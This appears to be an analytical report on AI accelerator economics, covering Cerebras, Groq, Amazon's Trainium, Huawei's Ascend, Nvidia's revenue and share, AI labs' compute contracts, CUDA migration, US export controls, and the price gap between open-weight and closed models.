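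Users' caches take up on-chip memory that the weights also need. The median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions is 142,016 tokens long. At DeepSeek R1's rate of about 500 megabytes per 8,192 tokens, it needs a cache of about 8.7 gigabytes. For 200 such users, the caches alone would fill 40 wafers. On-chip memory is therefore poorly suited to long agent sessions, although newer models reduce the problem. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that DeepSeek V4's attention design makes the cache 50 times smaller at a million tokens. A provider can also keep idle caches in cheaper memory elsewhere and load them when needed.

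### Cerebras and Groq in use

There is good evidence that Cerebras is fast. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) cites Artificial Analysis' measurement of 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras in May, 6.7 times the speed of the best GPU host and 23 times the average. Kimi K2.5 also has a trillion parameters, so OpenAI's lab figures for that model allow a rough comparison.

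| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, hosted on Cerebras | 981 |
| Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño in the lab | 694 |
| Kimi K2.5, Nvidia GB300, no speculative decoding | 182 |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest GPU host | about 146 |
| Kimi K2.6, average host | about 43 |

The speed gap between Cerebras and the GPU hosts is partly due to the hosts' choice of large batches. GPUs can run faster with the right software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one such program, TileRT, which reaches 500 tokens a second per user on Nvidia's B200.

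Fast inference on GPUs is expensive, though. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* put the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user, with fixed-length prompts, at $1.41 per million tokens on the B300, $2.10 on the GB300 and $5.92 on the GB200. On recorded agent sessions, none of the Nvidia and AMD chips with results reached that speed. Buyers who need 1,000 tokens a second may find no GPU service comparable to Cerebras, while those satisfied with 40 have little reason to pay for more speed. Cerebras could therefore do well in the market for fast, expensive inference without lowering the general price of tokens.

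We don't know whether it is also cheaper at ordinary speeds. The Decoder noted that Cerebras did not enter the April round of MLPerf. Artificial Analysis says its AgentPerf benchmark can evaluate chips that rely entirely on SRAM, but the first results, in June, covered only Nvidia and AMD.

OpenAI's use of Cerebras is evidence that the hardware works for a closed lab's customers. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model, on Cerebras at more than 1,000 tokens a second. The limited memory on each Cerebras wafer is a good reason to start with a smaller model. OpenAI marketed the model on speed, so the launch is not evidence of a lower serving cost. OpenAI may also become a competitor to Cerebras. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers have shown a model with the same nickname running on Jalapeño at 1.2 milliseconds a token,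 or about 830 tokens a second.

Groq sells access to open-weight models through its own cloud service, so its chips also work in production. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. The deal suggests that Nvidia saw demand for faster output than its GPUs provided, or wanted access to a competitor's ideas. Either motive would make sense even if Groq's chips were not cheaper than Nvidia's. The deal is a setback for buyers who hoped to depend less on Nvidia, because Nvidia can now sell Groq's approach itself.

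### Amazon's Trainium

Like Google's TPU, Trainium has a large multiplication grid, which suits some models much better than others, and a separate engine for communication between chips. Amazon links 144 Trainium3 chips in one system with about 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough to hold seven copies of Kimi K3 at 8-bit precision.

Trainium3's weak point for decode is memory bandwidth. Introl puts it at 4.9 terabytes a second, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists 8 for Nvidia's B200. If memory bandwidth alone limits decode, a Trainium3 chip produces about 61 per cent as many tokens as a B200, so it is cheaper per token only if it costs less than 61 per cent as much per hour. At SemiAnalysis' 2025 estimate of $1.95 an hour for the B200, the break-even is about $1.19. That seems achievable for a company that designs its own chips,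 since SemiAnalysis estimates Google's cost for Ironwood at $1.03, but Amazon's actual cost is not public.

Amazon's published claims do not show whether inference costs less per token on Trainium than on a GPU. Amazon says that customers including Anthropic have cut their training costs by up to 50 per cent "compared to alternatives", which it does not name. For inference, NAND Research's *AWS Releases Trainium3, Teases Trainium4* relays a claim of three times the output per chip and a quarter of the response time on gpt-oss, but the comparison is with Trainium2, not with a GPU.

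Deployments are stronger evidence than vendor claims. Amazon says its Bedrock service runs production work on Trainium3. SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic as the anchor customer around which Amazon built its chip business, and dates Anthropic's commitment to use Trainium to March 2024. A leading closed lab is unlikely to keep using a chip that doesn't work. It is harder to tell why Anthropic chose Trainium, because Amazon is also one of its largest investors and cloud suppliers. A shortage of Nvidia chips or a favorable contract could explain the choice as well as a low cost per token.

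At least at first, the software limited who could follow Anthropic in using Trainium. SemiAnalysis reports in another article that at launch programmers had to address Trainium3's cores individually or in pairs. Expert engineers at Amazon and Anthropic want that control, but most researchers prefer to treat eight cores as one unit, which Amazon did not plan to support until mid-2026. Any saving on Trainium has therefore probably gone first to Amazon and Anthropic, and later to hosts of open-weight models.

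### Huawei's Ascend

An Ascend chip has separate cores for matrix arithmetic and for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and each kind can run its own program. A dedicated engine exchanges data between chips without occupying the cores, which suits mixture-of-experts models because their tokens constantly move between chips. Huawei sells the current chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper memory and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory and is meant for decode and training.

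Each Huawei chip is much weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists the earlier Ascend 910C at 780 trillion operations a second, against 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's B200, and with 40 per cent of the B200's memory bandwidth. Huawei made up the difference by linking more chips, and its cluster used about four times as much power as Nvidia's rack. The extra power use is less of an obstacle where electricity is plentiful and Nvidia's chips are hard to buy.

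Huawei's Ascend chips clearly work in production. Shan and colleagues' article on DeepSeek V4 reports that DeepSeek has served part of its official API on Huawei chips since it released the model in April 2026. Only CUDA and Huawei's software supported V4 well on the first day, whereas only CUDA did so when DeepSeek released V3 and R1.

On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with figures from live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the figures as a two-hour snapshot in which requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, most of them cached. The median wait for a first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek compared the chip with an unnamed competitor, which 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, concludes from the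 code is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT, as a share of the competitor |
|---|---|
| Output speed for one stream, light load (332 tokens a second) | 94% |
| Total prefill output | 33% |
| Total decode output | 42% |
| Revenue per chip-hour (117.9 yuan against 318.1) | 37% |

The first three rows come from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). A lightly loaded Ascend is nearly as fast as the competitor for one user, but under heavy load it serves far fewer users. The last row is another measure of output, because DeepSeek values the tokens at its own API prices. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) specifies that these are the off-peak prices, so DeepSeek did not necessarily receive this amount. The figure is not a cost, although 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) reports it as one, which makes Ascend look 63 per cent cheaper than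 the B200.

Ascend is cheaper per token only if a chip-hour costs less than 37 per cent of the competitor's. The same 中财网 article puts monthly rent at 90,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT machine and 335,000 for a B200 machine, so the Ascend machine rents for 27 per cent as much. If the two machines hold the same number of chips, Ascend's cost per token is a little over a quarter lower. Traffic with less caching would narrow that advantage because it needs more prefill, where Ascend is weakest.

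Analysts at the research firm Bernstein reached a similar conclusion. According to 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026), they estimate that an Ascend 950 cluster earns back its purchase price in 11.4 months at 60 per cent use, about seven months sooner than a GB200 cluster. But they also say that the GB200 sells in China for three times its American price. If the payback period is proportional to the price, a GB200 bought at the American price would pay for itself in about six months, sooner than the Ascend. The evidence thus supports a cost advantage for the Ascend inside China, where Nvidia's chips are scarce and expensive, but suggests that the GB200 has the advantage elsewhere.

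Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that MiniMax, another Chinese lab, claims 1,589 tokens a second from each Ascend chip, level with Nvidia's GB300. This claim is harder to use because MiniMax compared its own M4 on the Huawei chip with other companies' models on the GB300, so a lighter model could account for the result.

DeepSeek and Huawei both gain from good results. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that Huawei needs a leading lab to prove its chips and that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing it needs. DeepSeek has at least made its claims easier to check than most vendors' by publishing the code for both Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis said in June that it would run the same tests on Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H200 and B200, which would be the first independent comparison of this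 kind.

Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's chips by 2028 or even 2027. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, with twice the computing power and memory bandwidth, in the first quarter of 2027. Ascend chips could then affect American closed labs even if none of them buys any, because DeepSeek's API competes with theirs and lower serving costs would let DeepSeek charge less.

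## Contracts and supplier accounts: how far AI companies depend on Nvidia

DeepSeek serves part of its traffic on Huawei's chips, Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's, and OpenAI has designed its own. Over the same period, Nvidia's revenue doubled. Both can be true because a company can stop depending on Nvidia in one sense and still depend on it in another. Three tests can distinguish these kinds of dependence.

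1. How much of a company's computing capacity comes from one vendor? The useful measure is computing power, which Epoch AI states in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed.
2. How much time and money would it take to move the work to another vendor's chips?
3. Can the vendor raise its price or delay deliveries without losing the customer?

### Nvidia's accounts

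Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from $81.6 billion two quarters earlier. It now reports data-centre sales to the largest cloud companies separately from sales to all other customers. The split for the latest quarter comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The earlier figures come from Nvidia's own breakdown. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

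| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Largest clouds | Other data-centre buyers | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 74.8% |

Nvidia's margin bears most directly on the third test. It stayed near 75 per cent while Google and Amazon greatly increased shipments of their own chips, whereas competition should have pushed it down if customers could easily leave. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the quarter to January 2027, which would mean its costs had risen from about 25 cents per dollar of sales to 28.5 cents. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing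 for the following fiscal year, presumably upwards. If Nvidia can pass on higher costs, it has considerable power over price.

Nvidia's margin is weaker evidence about the long run, because the market is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Almost any working accelerator sells well during a shortage. Nvidia's margin after supply catches up with demand would be better evidence.

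Nvidia also depends on its customers. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports that three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 per cent of revenue in the six months to July 2026, about $78 billion in total. They are hard to identify because Nvidia's *Segment Information* counts manufacturers that assemble servers for other companies as direct customers. One of the three may therefore buy for several cloud companies, which may also buy through other manufacturers.

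### Nvidia's share of computing capacity

*Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) compares Nvidia's sales to the largest clouds with what the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment. In the June 2026 quarter, the five operators spent $181.5 billion, and Nvidia's sales equaled 26.8 cents per dollar of that spending, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Nvidia's share can fall even while its revenue grows, if the operators' spending grows faster.

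This apparent retreat from Nvidia depends on the starting point. The clouds' spending had grown by 87 per cent in a year, so it was about $97 billion in mid-2025. Nvidia's recast sales of $24.2 billion were about 25 per cent of that, slightly less than its share in mid-2026. The spending also includes land, buildings and power equipment, so Nvidia's share falls when a cloud builds ahead of its chip deliveries, even if the cloud is not turning away from Nvidia.

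Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and its own TPUs supply around three quarters of that. Google's TPUs would then make up about 19 per cent of the total, leaving about a fifth at most for Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the rest. The other large clouds rely mostly on Nvidia.

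Google's chips are gaining ground. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That was twice the previous quarter's total and about a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025, though one quarter is too short to establish a trend. AMD seems to have gained much less. In August, Morgan (2026) judged in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems, even though its business was growing.

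All these estimates have wide margins of error. Most vendors don't disclose how many chips they sell, and Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue and assumed prices. It estimated that Nvidia sold 2.5 million Blackwell chips outside China up to October 2025, about 15 per cent below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive announced. H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic capacity, so they are a poor guide to decode performance, which memory usually limits.

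### What Anthropic has bought

Anthropic has gone furthest in spreading its purchases among the closed labs that do not design their own chips.

| Supplier | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Since 2024, expanded April 2026 | Trainium chips equal to about 500,000 H100s at one Indiana campus by the end of 2025, with a target of 1 gigawatt online in 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | October 2025, expanded April 2026 | Over 1 million TPUs, then several more gigawatts |
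| Microsoft | November 2025 | $30 billion of cloud capacity on Nvidia chips |
| CoreWeave | April 2026 | Cloud capacity |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | By May 2026 | All of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025. Trainium chips at the Indiana campus alone would account for up to half of that, and Anthropic also rented TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and more Trainium elsewhere. Measured by share of computing capacity, Anthropic does not depend on Nvidia. The SpaceX deal has since increased its reliance on Nvidia somewhat, because Colossus runs on Nvidia's GPUs.

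The price of that deal suggests that capacity was scarce. If $15 billion bought only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, almost three times the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800 in early 2025. The contract also covers part of Colossus 2, so the actual price is lower, but Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Anthropic had access to three kinds of chip, but still turned to Nvidia's at a high price when it needed capacity quickly.

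*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) breaks down Anthropic's first million TPUs. Broadcom was to sell 400,000 directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each in finished racks. Anthropic was to rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud under a contract that *TPUv7* values at $42 billion, or $70,000 each. Spread over five years of constant availability, the rental comes to about $1.60 an hour per TPU, well above the $1.21 that SemiAnalysis' tests imply for a buyer. But the rental price includes Google's margin, and Anthropic has to find space and power for the racks it buys. The companies have not published the length of the rental, and over three years the same sum would come to $2.66 an hour.

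The contracts also limit the flexibility that comes from having several suppliers. Anthropic can move work between chips freely, but it must still pay for the capacity it has committed to. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments.

### What OpenAI has bought

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, most of it from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI calculated this from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed, using the specifications of Nvidia's systems, so the estimate assumes that nearly all the chips were Nvidia's.

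OpenAI's announcements point to a much more varied fleet.

| Supplier | Announced | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, with OpenAI able to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it meets targets |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs |
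| Amazon | November 2025, expanded February 2026 | $38 billion of cloud capacity on Nvidia GPUs, then about 2 gigawatts of Trainium |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 megawatts through 2028 |

Excluding Amazon's GPUs, the table totals almost 29 gigawatts, about two thirds of it from non-Nvidia chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, so it cannot receive all of this capacity soon. Not all the announcements were firm contracts. Nvidia's was a letter of intent, and the investment that followed in February 2026 was $30 billion. OpenAI expects most production of its own Jalapeño chip near the end of 2027. Measured by share, OpenAI still depends on Nvidia, and the announcements mainly show that it wants to end that dependence.

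An AI company can get better terms from Nvidia because it might switch to other chips. Patel and colleagues argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its whole Nvidia fleet before it ran any TPUs, because Nvidia feared losing it as a customer. They think Nvidia would rather buy shares in the labs than cut its prices, because price cuts would lower its margin and frighten its own investors.

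That saving is probably smaller than it sounds. Suppose a lab orders $100 billion of chips and Nvidia buys $30 billion of the lab's shares. The lab needs only $70 billion from elsewhere, but its other shareholders now own less of it. If Nvidia paid a fair price for the shares, it gave no discount. Its investment made expensive chips easier to finance, which helps a company that spends more than it earns, but didn't make tokens cheaper to produce. The AMD deal is closer to a discount, since OpenAI receives AMD's shares as it buys AMD's chips.

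The two labs also have less bargaining power with Nvidia than their fame suggests. Epoch AI estimates that together they used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If one of them cancels an order during a shortage, Nvidia can sell the chips to another customer. Their bargaining power is increasing as their share grows.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

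Avoiding Nvidia usually means relying more on a cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the capacity a lab uses from the capacity it owns.

Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs are the main alternatives to Nvidia chips that a lab can get in quantity. Both companies sell competing models and have invested in Anthropic. According to Patel and colleagues, Google agreed to hold no more than 15 per cent of Anthropic, without voting rights, partly to get TPUs used outside Google.

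The third test therefore applies to Google as much as to Nvidia. Google could keep its newest TPUs for Gemini, or favour its own teams when capacity is short. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and its stake in Anthropic and the rental income give it reasons to treat Anthropic well. Supply is the more immediate problem. In late 2025 Patel and colleagues described electric power as Google's main bottleneck and said the company could take up to three years to agree terms with a new data-centre owner. Google worked around this by guaranteeing the rent of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company that leased buildings from former cryptocurrency miners.

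Anthropic's purchase of 400,000 TPUs gives it more protection, because it can keep using those chips whatever Google does, though it would still need Google's compiler to run new models on them.

Anthropic now has several powerful suppliers instead of one, each with a partial conflict of interest, but a lab in this position is still better off than one that buys only from Nvidia. Amazon and Google compete for Anthropic's business, and a lab whose software already runs on three kinds of chip can choose the cheapest for its next order.

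### TSMC and the memory makers

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and most of the chips that compete with them, including those of AMD, Amazon and Cerebras. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the detailed physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) gives the scale of this business as of July 2026. A lab that replaces Nvidia GPUs with TPUs still depends on TSMC, so an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could stop deliveries of both.

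Most accelerators also depend on the same few suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Outside China, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte and that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. At those prices, the B200's 180 gigabytes of usable memory would cost $1,800 to $3,600, or 28 to 56 per cent of the chip's production cost. A rise in memory prices raises the cost of every chip that uses it, and makers of lower-margin chips have less room to absorb the increase.

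Nvidia has reserved a great deal of this supply in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October 2026 quarter. Producing what it sold in that quarter cost about $29 billion, so at the same rate the commitments would cover more than three years. Nvidia plans to grow quickly, which would shorten that period. Rival chip designers have to compete for the remaining factory and memory capacity, so even a better chip may be hard to produce in sufficient numbers.

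Cerebras and Groq build memory into their chips, so they need far less from the memory makers, though Cerebras still relies on TSMC. Huawei uses Chinese factories because US rules keep it out of TSMC's, and those factories have older equipment.

### What it takes to leave CUDA

The second test depends mostly on software. Developers usually describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, as a series of operations such as matrix multiplications. For each operation PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. Kernels for Nvidia's GPUs use CUDA. A company that moves can keep most of its description of the model, and the work lies underneath:

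- kernels for the most expensive operations, which have to fit the new chip's arithmetic units
- programs that exchange data between chips
- the compiler settings that turn the model into instructions
- the parts of the serving program that store caches and group requests into batches
- tests that the model's output has not changed

Google has had difficulty supporting vLLM on its TPUs, and Ibarra and colleagues describe three designs. The first collected PyTorch operations into larger graphs before compiling them. The second, TorchAX, translated PyTorch operations into JAX, Google's own framework, because JAX had better support for TPUs. The translation caused many problems. The third, TorchTPU, makes a TPU appear to PyTorch as an ordinary device, so programmers can send a model to it with the same command they use for a GPU. Google planned to release TorchTPU in October 2026.

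TorchTPU removes the translation but not the need for special kernels. In Qwen3.5, for example, the attention step has 32 parts that look up earlier text but only 2 sets of stored results for them to read. When eight processors share the work, four processors need a copy of each set, and vLLM's method for this copying did not work on TPUs until engineers fixed it.

Small repairs of this kind can matter a lot. Google's engineers found that the software was sending two pieces of data between chips separately in each layer, so they combined the two transfers. That saved about 80 microseconds a layer, or 4.6 milliseconds over the 58 layers in DeepSeek-V3 that use the step. A system writing 100 tokens a second for one user, without speculative decoding, has only 10 milliseconds for each pass through the model. The saving was measured in isolation, so the gain in a running service may be smaller.

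Other tools aim to make kernels portable. OpenAI's Triton, a Python-like language, lets programmers write kernels for both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and PyTorch's standard compiler uses it. Triton helps less with TPUs, because TorchTPU uses Google's compiler, XLA. OpenAI's use of Codex on Jalapeño suggests that AI agents may reduce the work further.

Migrations away from Nvidia succeed most often at companies whose staff have rare expertise. Patel and colleagues note that Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers who know TPUs well, and that Google's best internal tools were not available to customers. Failures are less well documented because companies seldom announce them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to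 Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. DeepSeek's later success in serving V4 on Ascend is consistent with this report. Inference is usually easier to move than training because it runs on fewer chips at a time and tolerates faults better.

Habit also keeps programmers with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that open research papers mention. Mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled, from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but Nvidia remained the default. Researchers who learn on Nvidia's chips will probably write their next programs for them too. The count leaves out closed labs, which publish little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that a database of notable models lists training chips for only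 38 per cent of the closed models.

### Hosts and smaller clouds

Hosts of open-weight models depend more on Nvidia than the leading closed labs do by all three tests. Most run their models on Nvidia GPUs and wait for the open-source serving programs to support other chips. They also have less influence over who gets chips first.

Nvidia often finances its customers too. Tunguz calculated that by July 2026 Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and smaller clouds that buy its chips. It had also given guarantees for power and taken on leases. Customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. According to Shilov, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in the October quarter. Subtracting the $390 billion of supply commitments leaves about $150 billion for customers.

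Patel and colleagues claim that cloud companies Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together and Lambda, have a strong incentive to avoid TPUs and AMD's GPUs because they want early deliveries of Nvidia's next chips. They call rival products "off limits", but they infer this from the companies' incentives and cite no contract that forbids such purchases. At least one of the companies is an exception, since Crusoe told Reuters in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD chips. Nvidia's investments and its control of deliveries probably do make these companies slower to switch.

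Smaller buyers have become very important to Nvidia. Quarterly sales to data-centre customers other than the largest clouds almost tripled in the year to October 2026, from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion. Few of these customers design chips, as Google and Amazon do.

### Why Nvidia supports open weights

This helps explain why Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, why its chief executive signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, and why it is buying Hugging Face.

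When a customer switches from Gemini, which Google serves on TPUs, to a hosted open-weight model, the work probably moves to Nvidia GPUs. Switching from Claude often has the same effect, because Anthropic serves much of its traffic on TPUs and Trainium. Open weights also create buyers who would not otherwise need accelerators, such as a bank that runs a model on its own machines. These buyers are numerous and small, so each has less bargaining power than Google or OpenAI.

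Nvidia has conflicting interests in open-weight models. It owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and open-weight models tend to limit what those companies can charge. It has also warned investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers run it on competitors' chips. The clearest example so far is DeepSeek, which published the code for serving its models on Ascend chips. Nvidia's support for open-weight models will therefore probably last as long as new ones run best on its chips from the day they are released.

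### Chinese developers and export controls

For Chinese companies, the US government holds much of the power that the third test assigns to the vendor. Nvidia wants to sell to them and designed slower versions of its chips to comply with US export rules. According to Epoch AI, the government banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20, their much weaker replacement, in April 2025. The H20 had made up about 13 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales while it was legal. In February 2026 the government licensed small shipments of the more capable H200, but secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia still assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027.

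Nvidia doubled its revenue without that market. It can evidently do without Chinese customers for now, but the reverse is less certain.

Chinese labs could get round the ban by renting Nvidia's chips in data centres outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a US rule that restricted this from 19 November 2026. Anyone who wants to use advanced chips in a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now needs a licence. The rule's effect depends largely on how many licences the government grants and how well it can identify the final users of a cloud service.

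According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, would expect the time between major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost its overseas access completely. This is a worst-case expectation, and Moonshot has an interest in showing that the rule does harm or, to its own investors, that it can cope.

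Such a delay would matter to American closed labs because the cap on their prices depends on how good the best open-weight model is. If each new Kimi model arrives three months behind the closed labs and the gap grows by a day each day until the next release, Moonshot would be six months behind on average with releases every six months, and nine months behind with yearly releases. Other developers, including Amazon and Meta in the US, could partly make up for the delay with their own open models.

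Moonshot was short of chips even before the rule, so it paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3. A closed lab in that position would have lost the sales. Hosts with Nvidia chips outside China could serve some of the customers Moonshot turned away, and Moonshot's licence lets it seek a share of what the largest hosts earn. A chip shortage at the developer therefore limits its own revenue more than it limits its model's competition with closed labs.

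Chinese labs also differ in how easily they can move to Chinese chips. DeepSeek already serves customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the rule mainly threatens its training. A lab that has used only rented Nvidia GPUs would have to make the switch while competing for a limited supply of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's published serving code makes the switch quicker for inference, but nobody has published an equivalent for training a model of Kimi K3's size.

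## Price lists and the cost of a finished task

If open-weight models limit what closed labs can charge, closed labs' published prices should fall as good open models appear, and fall most where the open models come closest in quality. Price lists are public and dated, so outsiders can check this. But list prices are per token, while buyers want finished work, and comparing models by price per token can give a very different result from comparing them by cost per finished task.

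### The list-price gap at three dates

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, with the input price first. The prices for January 2025 and July 2026 come from Taboga, and the closed labs' November prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

| Date | Open-weight model | Leading closed model | Closed price ÷ open price | A cheaper closed model | Closed price ÷ open price |
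|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, $0.55 / $2.19 | OpenAI o1-preview, $15 / $60 | 27 | GPT-4o, $2.50 / $10 | about 4.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, $3 / $15 | Claude Fable 5, $10 / $50 | 3.3 | Grok 4.5, $2 / $6 | 0.7 input, 0.4 output |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 at its July price | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 / $40 | 2.7 | GPT-6.2 Sol, $2 / $10 | 0.7 |

The gap shrank mainly because the open-weight price rose. K3's output tokens cost nearly seven times as much as R1's had, while the leading closed price fell only from $60 to $50. K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1, so it probably costs more to serve, and Moonshot sold it as a frontier product. Cheaper open-weight models were still available, such as GLM-5.2, which in July cost $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, about a seventh and an eleventh of Fable 5's prices. The November row would change if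 Moonshot or the hosts have changed K3's price since July.

The size of the gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model scored two points below Fable 5 at 30 per cent of its price, and three points below the leading closed model at 60 per cent of its price. The leading closed model therefore scored one point higher than Fable 5 at half the price.

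For routine work, buyers compare open models with closed labs' cheaper products, and there the price gap is small or reversed. Tunguz (2026) blended July prices at nine input tokens to one output token. The median strong open-weight model was about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest, was roughly 90 per cent cheaper. GPT-5.3-Codex, which is closely related to GPT-5.2, costs $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, or about $3 in the same blend. If GPT-5.2 cost the same, V4 Flash cost around 30 cents in July. OpenAI has since listed GPT-6 Luna, its small model, at $0.10 and $0.50, or 14 cents blended, so Luna is probably cheaper than V4 Flash. The two may differ in quality, and smaller open models may cost less than either.

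### What the same work costs

Artificial Analysis runs each model through the same suite of tests, the Intelligence Index, and adds up the cost. Taboga reports these totals for July 2026.

| Model | List price relative to K3, input / output | Cost of the full run | Cost of the run relative to K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.3 / 3.3 | $5,631 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.7 / 1.7 | $3,753 | 1.5 |
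| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 / 2.0 | $3,443 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 / 1 | $2,437 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.5 / 0.3 | $712 | 0.3 |

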